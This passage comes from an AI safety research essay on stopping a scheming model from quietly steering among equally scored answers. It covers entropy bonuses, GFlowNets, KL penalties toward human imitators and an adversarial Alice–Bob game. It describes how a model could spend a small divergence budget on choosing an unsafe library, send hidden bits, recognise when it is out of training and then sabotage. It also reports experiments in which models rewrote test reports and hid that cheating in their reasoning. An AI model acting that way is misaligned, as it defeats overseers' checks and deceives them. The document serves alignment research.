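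A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and training treats the possible steps as a network of pipes. An amount of water equal to the total reward of all objects enters at the start, and an amount equal to its own reward leaves at each finished object. The model learns to predict the flow through each pipe so that, at every junction, as much flows in as flows out. If it then chooses each step in proportion to the flow, it produces an object x with probability

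π(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′).

Suppose a model writes a program by choosing library A or B and then one of two orders for the steps, and all four possible programs are acceptable. Each program scores 1, so four units of water enter, two go to each library and one reaches each program. Every program therefore has a probability of 1/4. The calculation doesn't use the secret bits z, so the answer carries no information about them. If one program scored 0.5 instead, its probability would be 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. Developers can favor the best answers more strongly by raising the reward to a power above 1.

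*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin and Naumov, 2023) showed that GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and a suitably chosen reward. In the random-integer experiment, where ordinary training had failed, GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's numbers and an even spread from 3.37 to about 0.0001. But that task has only about a hundred valid answers, so training can easily visit all of them.

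### An imaginary opponent

A player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) made this intuition exact in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* by proving that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward against an opponent who responds to the policy by changing the rewards within a limit. When the entropy weight α is 1, the opponent can choose any probability distribution q over the actions and replace each action's reward r(a) with r(a) − log q(a).

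In the paper's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and the best policy picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. The opponent does the most damage by choosing q equal to the policy, which makes both rewards about 2.31, so the player can't gain by favouring either action.

Both rewards went up in that example, and they always do, because −log q is never negative. An opponent who only raises rewards is not much of a threat. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, resolved this by penalising the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ that gives every action the same probability. The best policy stays the same, but the opponent can now subtract an amount Δ(a) from each reward, as long as

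Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

For every Δ within this limit, the policy's average reward is at least

E_π[R] − α KL(π‖π₀).

In the four-answer example, the opponent can reduce the reward of a model that always gives answer 3 by up to α log 4. With α = 0.1, the model's reward can fall from 1 to about 0.86. A model that chooses evenly among the four answers has a KL divergence of zero, so its average reward never falls below 1.

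If Δ is harm that the overseers' score misses, the guarantee covers some hidden flaws even when no one knows which answers have them. The opponent can lower an answer's reward by at most α log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy gives that answer. With α = 0.1, this limit is 0.14 for p = 1/4 and 0.69 for p = 1/1,000. With α = 0.001, it is less than 0.01 for both. The guarantee doesn't cover harms above the limit, such as the loss of a company's backups. It also doesn't cover a flaw that every acceptable answer shares, because the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others. The theorem also assigns rewards to single answers, so it would cover the ten-program backdoor only if training treated all ten programs as one task.

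Protection therefore depends on a large α. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, stress that an entropy bonus gives robustness only when it is relatively large. In one experiment, they trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. With ordinary training, the robot always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while with an entropy bonus it used many routes and often got past.

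### Why training falls short of the optimum

Pfau and Irving expect that finding the best maximum-entropy policy is intractable for most tasks. If so, a developer can't argue that a model is safe on the grounds that the best policy would be safe.

Trajectory balance, a common way of training GFlowNets, can leave out acceptable answers. The model learns an estimate Ẑ of the total reward of all answers. For text, training adjusts Ẑ and the policy π until Ẑ × π(y) = R(y) for each answer it looks at. In the four-answer example, the right solution is Ẑ = 4 with probability 1/4 for each answer. But a model that gives only answers 3 and 4, each half the time, can also meet the condition for those answers by setting Ẑ = 2, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. If training looks only at the model's own answers, the error is zero even though the model never gives answers 1 and 2.

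Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a general bound on this kind of error. With trajectory balance, the KL divergences between the model's distribution and the target, added up in both directions, are at most

2√(2κL),

where L is the average training loss and κ measures how badly the training samples miss the answers on which the two distributions disagree. With L = 0.0001 and the best possible coverage, κ = 1, the bound is about 0.03. With κ = 1,000,000 it is about 28, which allows the model to be very far from the target. If training never sees the missing answers, κ is infinite and the bound is empty. Even with good coverage, cutting the error to a tenth can take 100 times as many training steps, and an error remains if the network can't represent the target.

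A misaligned model could avoid writing programs that do not serve S, which is a form of exploration hacking. Developers can improve coverage by training on answers from other sources, but someone has to supply those answers.

The number of worthless answers also limits how large α can be. Suppose that worthless answers, which score 0, outnumber acceptable ones, which score 1, by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The best policy gives acceptable answers more than half of its probability only if exp(1/α) is greater than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so α must be below about 0.0014. At that value of α, each bit of hidden message lowers the objective by only about 0.001, so a model that falls 0.01 short of the best possible objective could be sending ten bits per answer.

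Experiments with language models show that the usable range of coefficients is narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus for the average entropy of its tokens. With a coefficient of 0.005, the model's probabilities had spread almost evenly over its whole vocabulary by step 40, and it wrote mostly meaningless text. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this.

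Their remedy applies the bonus only to plausible tokens, at the points in an answer where the model is most uncertain, and keeps entropy near its starting level. On five mathematics benchmarks, a majority vote among the model's answers was 54.6% accurate on average, compared with 48.7% without a bonus and 49.2% with an ordinary one. But the restriction to plausible tokens could preserve a hidden preference, because if the model starts out giving the safe library a tiny probability, the bonus won't apply to that library.

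### Sixty bits of variable names

Pfau and Irving also point out that, away from the optimum, a model can raise its entropy without becoming any safer. Suppose a program has 20 variables and each can have any of 8 equally good names. Each name can contribute up to log₂8 = 3 bits of entropy, or 60 bits in total. The program can also use either a safe or an unsafe library, which the checks can't distinguish. That choice can add 1 more bit, for a maximum of 61.

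| How the model chooses | Entropy in bits | Programs with the unsafe library |
|---|---|---|
| Random names, random library | 61 | 50% |
| Random names, always the unsafe library | 60 | 100% |
| Random names, always the safe library | 60 | 0% |
| Ten names fixed, random library | 31 | 50% |

A model that always picks the unsafe library has 60 of the maximum 61 bits of entropy, or 98.4%, and so does a model that always picks the safe one. The model with only 31 bits uses the unsafe library half the time. A developer who accepted only models with at least 98% of the maximum would therefore accept the model that always uses the unsafe library and reject the one that uses it half the time.

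High entropy limits hidden messages. The number of bits a model can send per answer is at most the gap between its entropy and the maximum, so the models with 60 bits of entropy can send at most one bit. But one bit is enough to choose the unsafe library every time. A developer also needs to know the maximum to calculate the gap, and nobody knows the maximum for a real program.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another place to vary their wording. If the bonus counts every token, a model can word its reasoning differently each time and still always choose the unsafe library.

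Even the optimal policy can be unsafe if every text counts as a different answer. Suppose the unsafe library needs two more variables than the safe one, each with 8 possible names. There are now 2⁶⁶ programs with the unsafe library and 2⁶⁰ with the safe one, so a model that chose evenly among them would use the unsafe library 64 times out of 65. Bengio and colleagues proved a similar result for molecules. If every sequence of building steps counts as a separate outcome, the probability of each molecule is proportional to its reward times the number of ways to build it, which can make larger molecules exponentially more likely.

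GFlowNets avoid this for molecules because a computer can tell when two sequences of steps built the same molecule. With text, different words count as different objects unless someone specifies which texts are equivalent. Using standard variable names would remove the 60 bits in this example, but with the same limits as for hash constraints.

### Rewarding different meanings

A language model's answers can lose much of their variety in meaning while keeping most of their variety in wording. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on the quality of its answers. On a benchmark that counts how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, its average fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

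Their method, Darling, has the model write eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. For comparison, they tried rewarding unusual wording instead of unusual meaning. The table shows the results. The mathematics accuracy comes from a separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

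| Training reward | Win rate for answer quality | Different meanings per prompt | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 14.3% |
| Quality | 48.7% | 2.08 | 23.4% |
| Quality × variety of wording | 53.8% | 3.59 | 22.5% |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 55.2% | 5.49 | 26.9% |

Rewarding variety of meaning therefore also improved quality. When Li and colleagues rewarded variety of wording on mathematics problems, the model often exploited the reward, even without a hidden goal, by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

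In another example, a user asks for one shop to try first for a leather wallet. A 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, giving a different reason for Bellroy the second time. This kind of training would make it harder for a model to keep a hidden preference for one shop, because the classifier can detect which shop the model names.

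The unsafe library is a harder case. Eight programs with eight different algorithms could all get full marks for variety while using the same unsafe library. The classifier would have to treat the choice of library as a difference in meaning, and give it enough weight that other differences could not make up for a shared library. A developer who knew that the library mattered could test for it directly.

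*SetPO* (2026) represents the meaning of each complete answer as a list of numbers and rewards answers that are far from the others. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses variety of meaning only to order the training questions, and relies on a token-level penalty to keep entropy from collapsing. This method would not make a model's choice of library more random.

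Models can also game a reward for variety of meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), several models held long conversations while training rewarded them for moving away in meaning from earlier messages and from one another. Measured variety rose substantially, but the models came to rely on repeated tokens and patterns, which differed from run to run, and the reward did not produce lasting, meaningful variety. It is also unclear whether entropy bonuses improve ordinary performance. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without them.

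These experiments aimed to make models more accurate, varied or creative, not to stop a model from pursuing a hidden objective. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* lists GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning among the methods for researchers to test against hidden objectives.

The closest existing evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to find loopholes in regulations. An entropy bonus only marginally changed what the model found. Making the penalties in its reward 20 times larger delayed the first success, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. The reward favoured finding loopholes, so the entropy bonus had to work against it. In exploitable search, the harmful answer earns no more visible reward than the others, so a much weaker bonus might be enough to change the model's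 choice.

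## Does keeping a model close to human behaviour prevent the misuse?

An entropy bonus spreads probability over every acceptable text, including texts that no programmer would write. In the discussion under *Unexploitable search*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes keeping the AI close to human behaviour instead. Given the AI's unfinished work at any point, a person would continue it as effectively and safely as they can. Developers would train a second model to predict these continuations, then penalise the AI's KL divergence from that model. Greenblatt argues that this discourages actions that are highly unusual compared with human work, which are probably harmful more often than others.

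### The best policy under the penalty

Let π₀ be the reference policy, here the imitator. Training maximises

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, works as it does for the entropy bonus, the special case in which π₀ gives every answer the same probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π₀ as a prior belief about which answer to give and the reward as evidence that updates it.

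If two answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this a filter, because training raises the total probability of the accepted answers without changing their relative proportions. Suppose that, in the toy game, people who answer correctly give answers 1 to 4 with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 1% and 29%. The best policy then gives answer 3, which serves the secret objective S, 1% of the time. With an entropy bonus, it would be 25%.

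A human reference also removes the problem with variable names, where a model that chose evenly among programs used the unsafe library 64 times out of 65. A model that imitates people uses that library as often as they do, because extra ways to name the variables only divide the same probability among more programs.

Sending hidden messages also makes the model diverge from the imitator. If the imitator does not see the secret bits z, the average divergence, in bits, is at least the number of bits that the answer reveals about z. A model that averages 5 bits of divergence per answer can therefore send at most 5 bits per answer.

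The penalty discourages a model from behaving better than humans as well as worse. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference policy sometimes gives bad outputs, so does the policy that scores best on the penalised objective, and a model that gives fewer scores lower. If people use the unsafe library in a tenth of their programs, a model that never used it would be penalised for about 0.15 bits of divergence.

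These results describe the optimum, and ordinary training may end up elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted the right answer to each question and one particular wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each of the 64 questions had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, within the noise of where it started, but training with larger steps raised it by about 60 percentage points. Because all the questions share one set of parameters, an answer that earns reward on every question is reinforced by all of them, while the other questions push down an answer that earns reward on only one. Such training could strengthen a habit of using a flawed library that passes the checks in every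 program.

### What a KL budget buys

Suppose people do something with probability q and the trained model does it with probability α. Whatever else the model does, its divergence from people, in bits, is at least

α log₂(α/q) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

A model reaches this minimum by changing only how often the event happens and otherwise behaving exactly as people do.

If people cause an event one time in a million and a model causes it half the time, the first term is about 9.5 bits and the second is −0.5, so the total is about 9 bits. If the model causes it every time, the total is about 20 bits. More generally, if the total is limited to B bits, the model's probability of causing the event is at most (B + 1)/log₂(1/q).

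| How often people do it | Cost of doing it half the time | Cost of doing it every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.7 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in a million | 9.0 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 1 in 10³⁰ (the ten-program backdoor) | 48.8 bits | 99.7 bits |

Rare misuse requires a much smaller departure from human behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL divergence needed to raise an event's probability from q to α as α log(α/q), when α is small but much larger than q. Raising a one-in-a-million event to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times more likely but adds only about 0.12 bits of divergence per answer.

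Kwa and colleagues used this to prove that a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real usefulness, the penalty works. A visible reward between 0 and 1 can't have such extremes, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. But a secret objective has no such upper limit. If it depends on one very large success, a small increase in the chance of that success is enough to advance it. A KL penalty therefore relies on the low-stakes assumption, which limits the damage from any one answer.

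β determines how much reward a misaligned model gives up. Suppose humans cause some event in one in a million answers, and the best policy causes it at the same rate. Suppose also that β is 0.01 and the developer accepts any model whose objective is within 0.01 of the best. An accepted model can then be one nat away from the best policy, which is enough to cause the event in about 9% of answers. If β is 0.1, an accepted model can cause it in about 1.2% of answers.

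### Long answers and cheap harms

For a language model, the divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average limit of 0.01 bits per token therefore allows 20 bits over a program of 2,000 tokens, and the model doesn't have to spread them evenly. It can match human behaviour on 1,999 tokens and use all 20 bits on the token that chooses which library to import. That is enough to always pick a library that humans would pick about one time in a million. Capping the total for each answer would stop the limit from growing with length, but a long answer may need more bits to be good.

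Many harmful choices diverge very little from human behaviour because people make them too. In the earlier example of two encryption libraries, one of which has a flaw that only the model knows about, half of all engineers might use each. Always choosing the flawed one then diverges from human behaviour by one bit per program. Over 100 programs the divergence adds up to 100 bits, but a penalty on each answer doesn't detect the pattern because it measures only one bit at a time.

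Omissions incur an even smaller penalty. If 999 in 1,000 human advisers would also have missed the problem in Pfau and Irving's research-advice example, the model can omit it every time for a penalty of about 0.0014 bits. This kind of penalty can be large for sabotage that no person would commit by accident, such as a backdoor that needs ten matching features, but it can't make the model disclose information it has and people lack.

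### Why imitating whole answers can fail

How well the penalty works depends on its reference policy, which is commonly the model developers had before reinforcement learning. Greenblatt objects that this model might be much less capable than people, or might itself be scheming, meaning that it hides its goals while working towards them. It also shares whatever preferences the trained model started with. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a task, reinforcement learning already tends to settle on the one closest to the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from that model therefore does little to remove a hidden preference it already had.

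Training an imitator on human work prevents the misuse only if the imitator is honest. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, assumes as a worst case that the model is a schemer and knows how its developers train and use it. It also assumes that training tasks look the same as real ones, that training works as expected on any data, and that a few actions can't cause a catastrophe.

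Imitation works well when each answer is a single token, such as a yes-or-no verdict on whether some code has a bug. Suppose there are a billion such tasks. People label a random 1%, or 10 million, and developers train the model on those labels before it does the rest. The model can't tell which tasks are in the training set, so if it gave wrong verdicts on purpose, it would do so in training too and the labels would correct it. The write-up's estimate is at most a few deliberate failures in the training set and therefore at most a few hundred among the billion tasks, a rate on the order of one in 10 million. This works even if people can't recognise a harmful answer, as long as they don't give one themselves.

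This argument fails for longer answers. Suppose people write full answers to 1% of the tasks and the model learns to imitate them. On any new task, it starts writing as a person would, since it might be in training. Sooner or later it makes a small mistake that people rarely make. It can notice this when it rereads its text, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one. For example, a model might be unable to write a function of exactly 100 lines but can easily count the lines afterwards. It can then conclude that no person wrote this text, so it is not in training and can finish the answer however it likes. In the worst case, it does this on all the remaining 99% of tasks. Audits would catch blatant sabotage, but only when people can recognise it.

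### Continuing the model's own text

The solution is to train the imitator on answers that begin with AI-written text and continue with human text. In the simplest version, each answer has ten words. People solve 0.1% of the billion tasks, and a first model learns to imitate their first words. That model then writes the first word of each answer for the next 0.1% of tasks, people complete the answers, and a second model learns to imitate their second words. Ten rounds produce ten models, each trained on the kind of beginnings it will see in use. Because each model learned from a million tasks, the write-up estimates that it deliberately fails at most about once in a million tasks, or once in 100,000 for all ten together.

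Nobody could train a separate model for every word of a long program, so the practical version works in chunks:

1. People write full answers to 0.5% of the tasks, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model answers a new task, and developers cut its answer into chunks of about 200 words.
3. At the start of each chunk, a person reads what the model has written so far and writes the next 200 words.
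4. The model trains on these human chunks, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until people have worked on 1% of the tasks.

When training includes answers that begin with the model's own writing, the model can't use recognition of its writing to tell whether it is in training. Each chunk must be short enough that the model can't recognise it as its own before finishing it. Developers can choose a length at which a classifier trained to distinguish AI text from human text never becomes confident. The write-up conjectures that, with a billion tasks, the model would deliberately fail at a rate of at most about one in 10 million, but nobody has proved or measured this.

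A commenter pointed out that the method is very close to DAgger, an established technique for training a machine to imitate an expert. The learner acts, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner has reached, and the learner trains on those demonstrations. Without them, small mistakes take the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, and the errors accumulate. The write-up now acknowledges the similarity and presents applying the idea to scheming as its main novelty.

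This takes a lot of human labour. If answers average 2,000 words, the first 5 million answers come to 10 billion words, and the chunks for the other 5 million tasks add another 10 billion. The write-up estimates that writing all the chunks for a task takes less than ten times as much work as writing one full answer.

Using the imitator for a KL penalty is harder still. The imitator must assign probabilities to text from another model, which reinforcement learning has pushed away from human style, so it can detect much sooner that the text isn't from its training on human answers. A scheming imitator could then give catastrophic answers a high probability, and the penalty would steer the other model towards them. The write-up suggests training the imitator on beginnings written by the other model, with much shorter chunks, which would further raise the cost of human data.

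### When the imitator is unsure

Even an honest imitator can be a poor substitute for the person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. Suppose a person would never delete the backups, but the imitator, having seen limited data, gives this a 1% chance. By the measure used in imitation training, the imitator is only about 0.015 bits from the person. A model that deletes the backups 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, yet its divergence from the person is infinite.

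Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Let U be any measure of success that the AI might pursue, and let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that does nearly as well as possible on U and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is below

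K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x, v is the level of success the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant.

For every program that explains the human data, the imitator must also give weight to a second program that behaves identently until E happens and then pursues U. Both fit the data equally well, because E has never happened. The second program is longer by at most the sum above, so if the sum is 20 bits, its weight is at least about a millionth of the first program's. A policy that switches to pursuing U after E therefore incurs a penalty of at most about 20 bits. It incurs this penalty only once, because the imitator then predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

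Collecting more human data hardly helps. Some simple events that had never happened occur in the new data, so K(E) rises, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

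The theorem holds for any U, so U could be a secret objective S. A model that diverged from the imitator by 20 bits once could then pursue a cross-query objective indefinitely. Diverging once is enough only because the AI's whole life is treated as one unbroken sequence. If the imitator predicted each answer without seeing the earlier ones, the model would have to diverge again every time.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with a copy of the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B as the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and Mixtral was also the reference policy. Each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits.

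With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget early to establish mutual silence, which then took little more to maintain. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it only partly succeeded in establishing this silence. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a frequency of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep silent in even that share of real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not make the silence less frequent.

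The silent teacher result confirms that an agent can use a small KL budget to switch to a simple behaviour, but not the theory's claim that nearly optimal strategies are simple. Cohen and colleagues say that their agent and Mixtral were too weak to test the theorem directly.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model predicts that an engineer would choose library A 90% of the time and library B 10%, and another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then chooses A 60% of the time and B 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 30%.

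If the set of candidate models includes the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. So any policy within b bits of the imitator is also within b bits of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do. Developers can make it as likely as they want that the set includes the true model by keeping more candidates, but the imitator then asks for help more often. Consensus sampling is similar in that it rejects answers that only one of several models would write.

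Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and no leading language model works this way. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible. They prove that the imitator's need for help fades over time. Even a perfect imitator would still allow everything in the table above at the listed number of bits, including the one-bit choice between two libraries.

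### KL penalties and flawed tests

Most experiments with KL penalties use the model's starting point as the reference and study reward hacking, where the harmful behaviour earns extra reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a weak AI judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training, and that some recent projects that score answers by fixed rules have dropped it. Their method discourages solutions where small changes to the model change its reward sharply, and it limited reward hacking better than a KL penalty. The method does not address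 a choice between answers that earn the same reward.

AISI ran the most relevant experiments, which Golechha, Black and Bloom reported in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open-weight models on very hard programming problems with flawed tests. A program could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, by exiting before the tests ran, or by rewriting the test report. The instructions described these tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, learned to use the tricks under most of the penalty weights tried. They learned faster when the penalty was weaker.

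In June 2026, the same researchers at UK AISI examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model three times with a penalty weight of 0.02 and three times without a penalty. The model learned to cheat in both cases, but with the penalty it consistently mentioned cheating less. It often described an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning, then wrote a program that exploited the tests. A Qwen model of the same size hid its cheating in this way about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

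The researchers currently attribute the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its behaviour to the penalty being applied to the reasoning as well as the program. The original model rarely writes about cheating, so writing about it increased the penalty, and these tricks are simple enough to carry out without writing about them first. The reward for cheating was still far larger than the penalty, which made up only about 2% to 3% of the training signal. Applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the mismatch. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning nearly eliminated it, although the researchers are unsure what side effects this might have.

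A penalty for departing from human continuations might do better, since few people asked not to cheat would rewrite a test report. Reward would also pull less strongly against the penalty in exploitable search, because the harmful answer earns no more visible reward than the others. But a model needs even less written reasoning to choose one library over another than to cheat on a test, so a penalty that covered the reasoning could remove the best clue to why it made that choice.

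### Pfau's objections

Pfau agreed that a KL penalty towards an imitator or a base model would be worth having, but at first thought it had the same problems as an entropy bonus. He thought training might not find the best policy, and that the penalty is a sum over tokens, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Greenblatt replied that these problems are no worse for the penalty than for Pfau and Irving's own proposal, a game between two models.

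Penalising divergence from human behaviour does better than rewarding entropy when people rarely make the harmful choice. In the example with 60 bits of variable names, a model that always used the unsafe library was one bit short of the maximum entropy. If half of all programmers use that library, the KL penalty is also one bit. If only 1 in 1,000 do, the penalty is about 10 bits, and the model can't reduce it by varying its variable names.

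Pfau withdrew the objection after reading the details of Greenblatt's method, but raised others. The first is that human ability limits the method. Suppose β is 0.1 and a person's draft passes every check one time in 1,000. The best policy then passes about 96% of the time. If a person's draft passes only one time in a million, the best policy passes about 2% of the time. The developer can lower β to 0.01, and the model will then nearly always pass, but the penalty for one-in-a-million sabotage also falls to a tenth of what it was. An idea that people would have once in a trillion attempts takes about 40 bits of divergence from human behaviour, and a model allowed that much divergence for good ideas can use it for harm instead.

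Greenblatt accepts that imitation alone may not be competitive, because it can't discover new ways of reasoning. He suggests using each imitator to help people write better answers, then training the next imitator on those answers, although the rate of deliberate failures would rise with each round. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect their approach to reach decent superhuman performance but not the best possible.

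Pfau's second objection is that Greenblatt's method needs a continuing supply of human work, because people must respond to what the current model writes. He is considering AI systems that match people in all areas and do AI research themselves, and he does not want to assume cheap access to sufficiently capable people. With such access, he could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method, and the amount of human work it needs would matter a great deal.

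He also asks how long the method takes to undo a bad start. Suppose a model has learned to import an insecure package in the first chunk of every program. Training that relies only on sampled programs never includes one without the package, so it has nothing better to reinforce. The KL penalty can do better because developers can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, including ones the model never writes. If people import the package 1% of the time, the penalty pushes towards the alternatives from the first step. But the push is proportional to β and fades as the model approaches the human rate. A person continuing a program that already contains the package may work with it, so the penalty on later chunks would do little to discourage the import.

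## Can a game between two models make the choice harmless?

Pfau and Irving's own remedy doesn't require ongoing human work. They would train two models, Alice and Bob, against each other, so that Alice loses if Bob can predict what kind of acceptable answer she will give. They design the game to counter a model's pursuit of a secret objective S and leave hidden messages out of its scope. They credit the idea of controlling randomness through a game to David Dalrymple (Davidad).

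### How the game works

For each request, the game has four steps:

1. Bob picks a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil" and accepts the rest. He does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's classifier accepts the answer, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier labels the answer evil, Bob has to write one that his classifier accepts and that scores about as well as Alice's. He wins if he can, and Alice wins if he can't.

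Bob doesn't know S, so "evil" is only his label, and he may apply it to a harmless answer because he expects Alice to give it. The last step stops him from labelling everything evil. "About as well" has to include "better", because otherwise Alice could win by giving a worthless answer whenever Bob accepts only good ones.

In the toy game, answers 1 to 4 are correct and answer 3 serves S. Bob's best classifiers accept one correct answer and label everything else evil, so Alice wins only if she gives the answer he accepts. If she gives answer 3 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, Bob accepts answer 1 and she wins 10% of rounds. If she always gives answer 3, he accepts a different one and she never wins. If she chooses evenly, she wins 25% of rounds whichever answer he accepts, which is the most she can guarantee. Bob has to be unpredictable too, because if he accepted answer 2 half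 the time, Alice could always give answer 2 and win half the rounds. At the equilibrium both choose evenly, so Alice serves S a quarter of the time, even though Bob has no information about S.

In *Unexploitable Search*, Bob chooses with equal probability among classifiers written 1[Y = yᵢ], one for each top-scoring answer yᵢ. Each classifier outputs 1 when Alice's answer is yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Since the classifier is for evil, this could mean that Bob labels only yᵢ evil. Alice would then win 75% of rounds in the toy game, and Bob could do better by labelling two more answers evil. The paper's proof sketch, however, requires Bob to accept only yᵢ.

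To see why, suppose there are n top-scoring answers. Every classifier worth using accepts at least one of them, since otherwise Bob has no good answer to write. Each answer's total is the sum of the probabilities of the classifiers that accept it. The n totals add up to at least 1, so unless every total is exactly 1/n, at least one is larger than 1/n. If Alice always gives that answer, she wins more than 1/n of the time. Bob can therefore hold her to 1/n only by choosing evenly among classifiers that each accept exactly one of the n answers.

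### Does an even choice keep half the answers good?

Pfau and Irving first aim only to bring the probability of a bad answer down to one half. Their *symmetric solutions assumption* is that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible reward. This would hold, for example, if every bad program were a good program with one or more subtle flaws that somebody could remove without losing much reward. From this assumption they conclude that at least half of Alice's answers are good when she chooses evenly.

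An even choice among acceptable answers can return a bad one more than half the time, even if every bad answer has a good one next to it. Suppose a request has ten acceptable programs, one clean and nine copies of it with a flaw added. Each flawed program has the clean one next to it, but an even choice returns a flawed program 90% of the time. The bound of one half requires each bad answer to have a good partner of its own. If as many as m bad answers can share a partner, the bad share can reach m/(m + 1).

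Pfau and Irving's illustration can fail in this way. A program with ten places where a flaw could go has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and only one has no flaws. Choosing among them with equal probability would produce a flawed program 99.9% of the time.

The pairing does exist for any single flaw. Each version with the flaw has an otherwise identical version without it, so exactly half of the 1,024 versions contain the flaw. Choosing evenly among the versions would therefore meet the weak goal against an attacker who needs one particular flaw, but it would do almost nothing against an attacker who can use any of the ten.

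### What the ideal equilibrium adds

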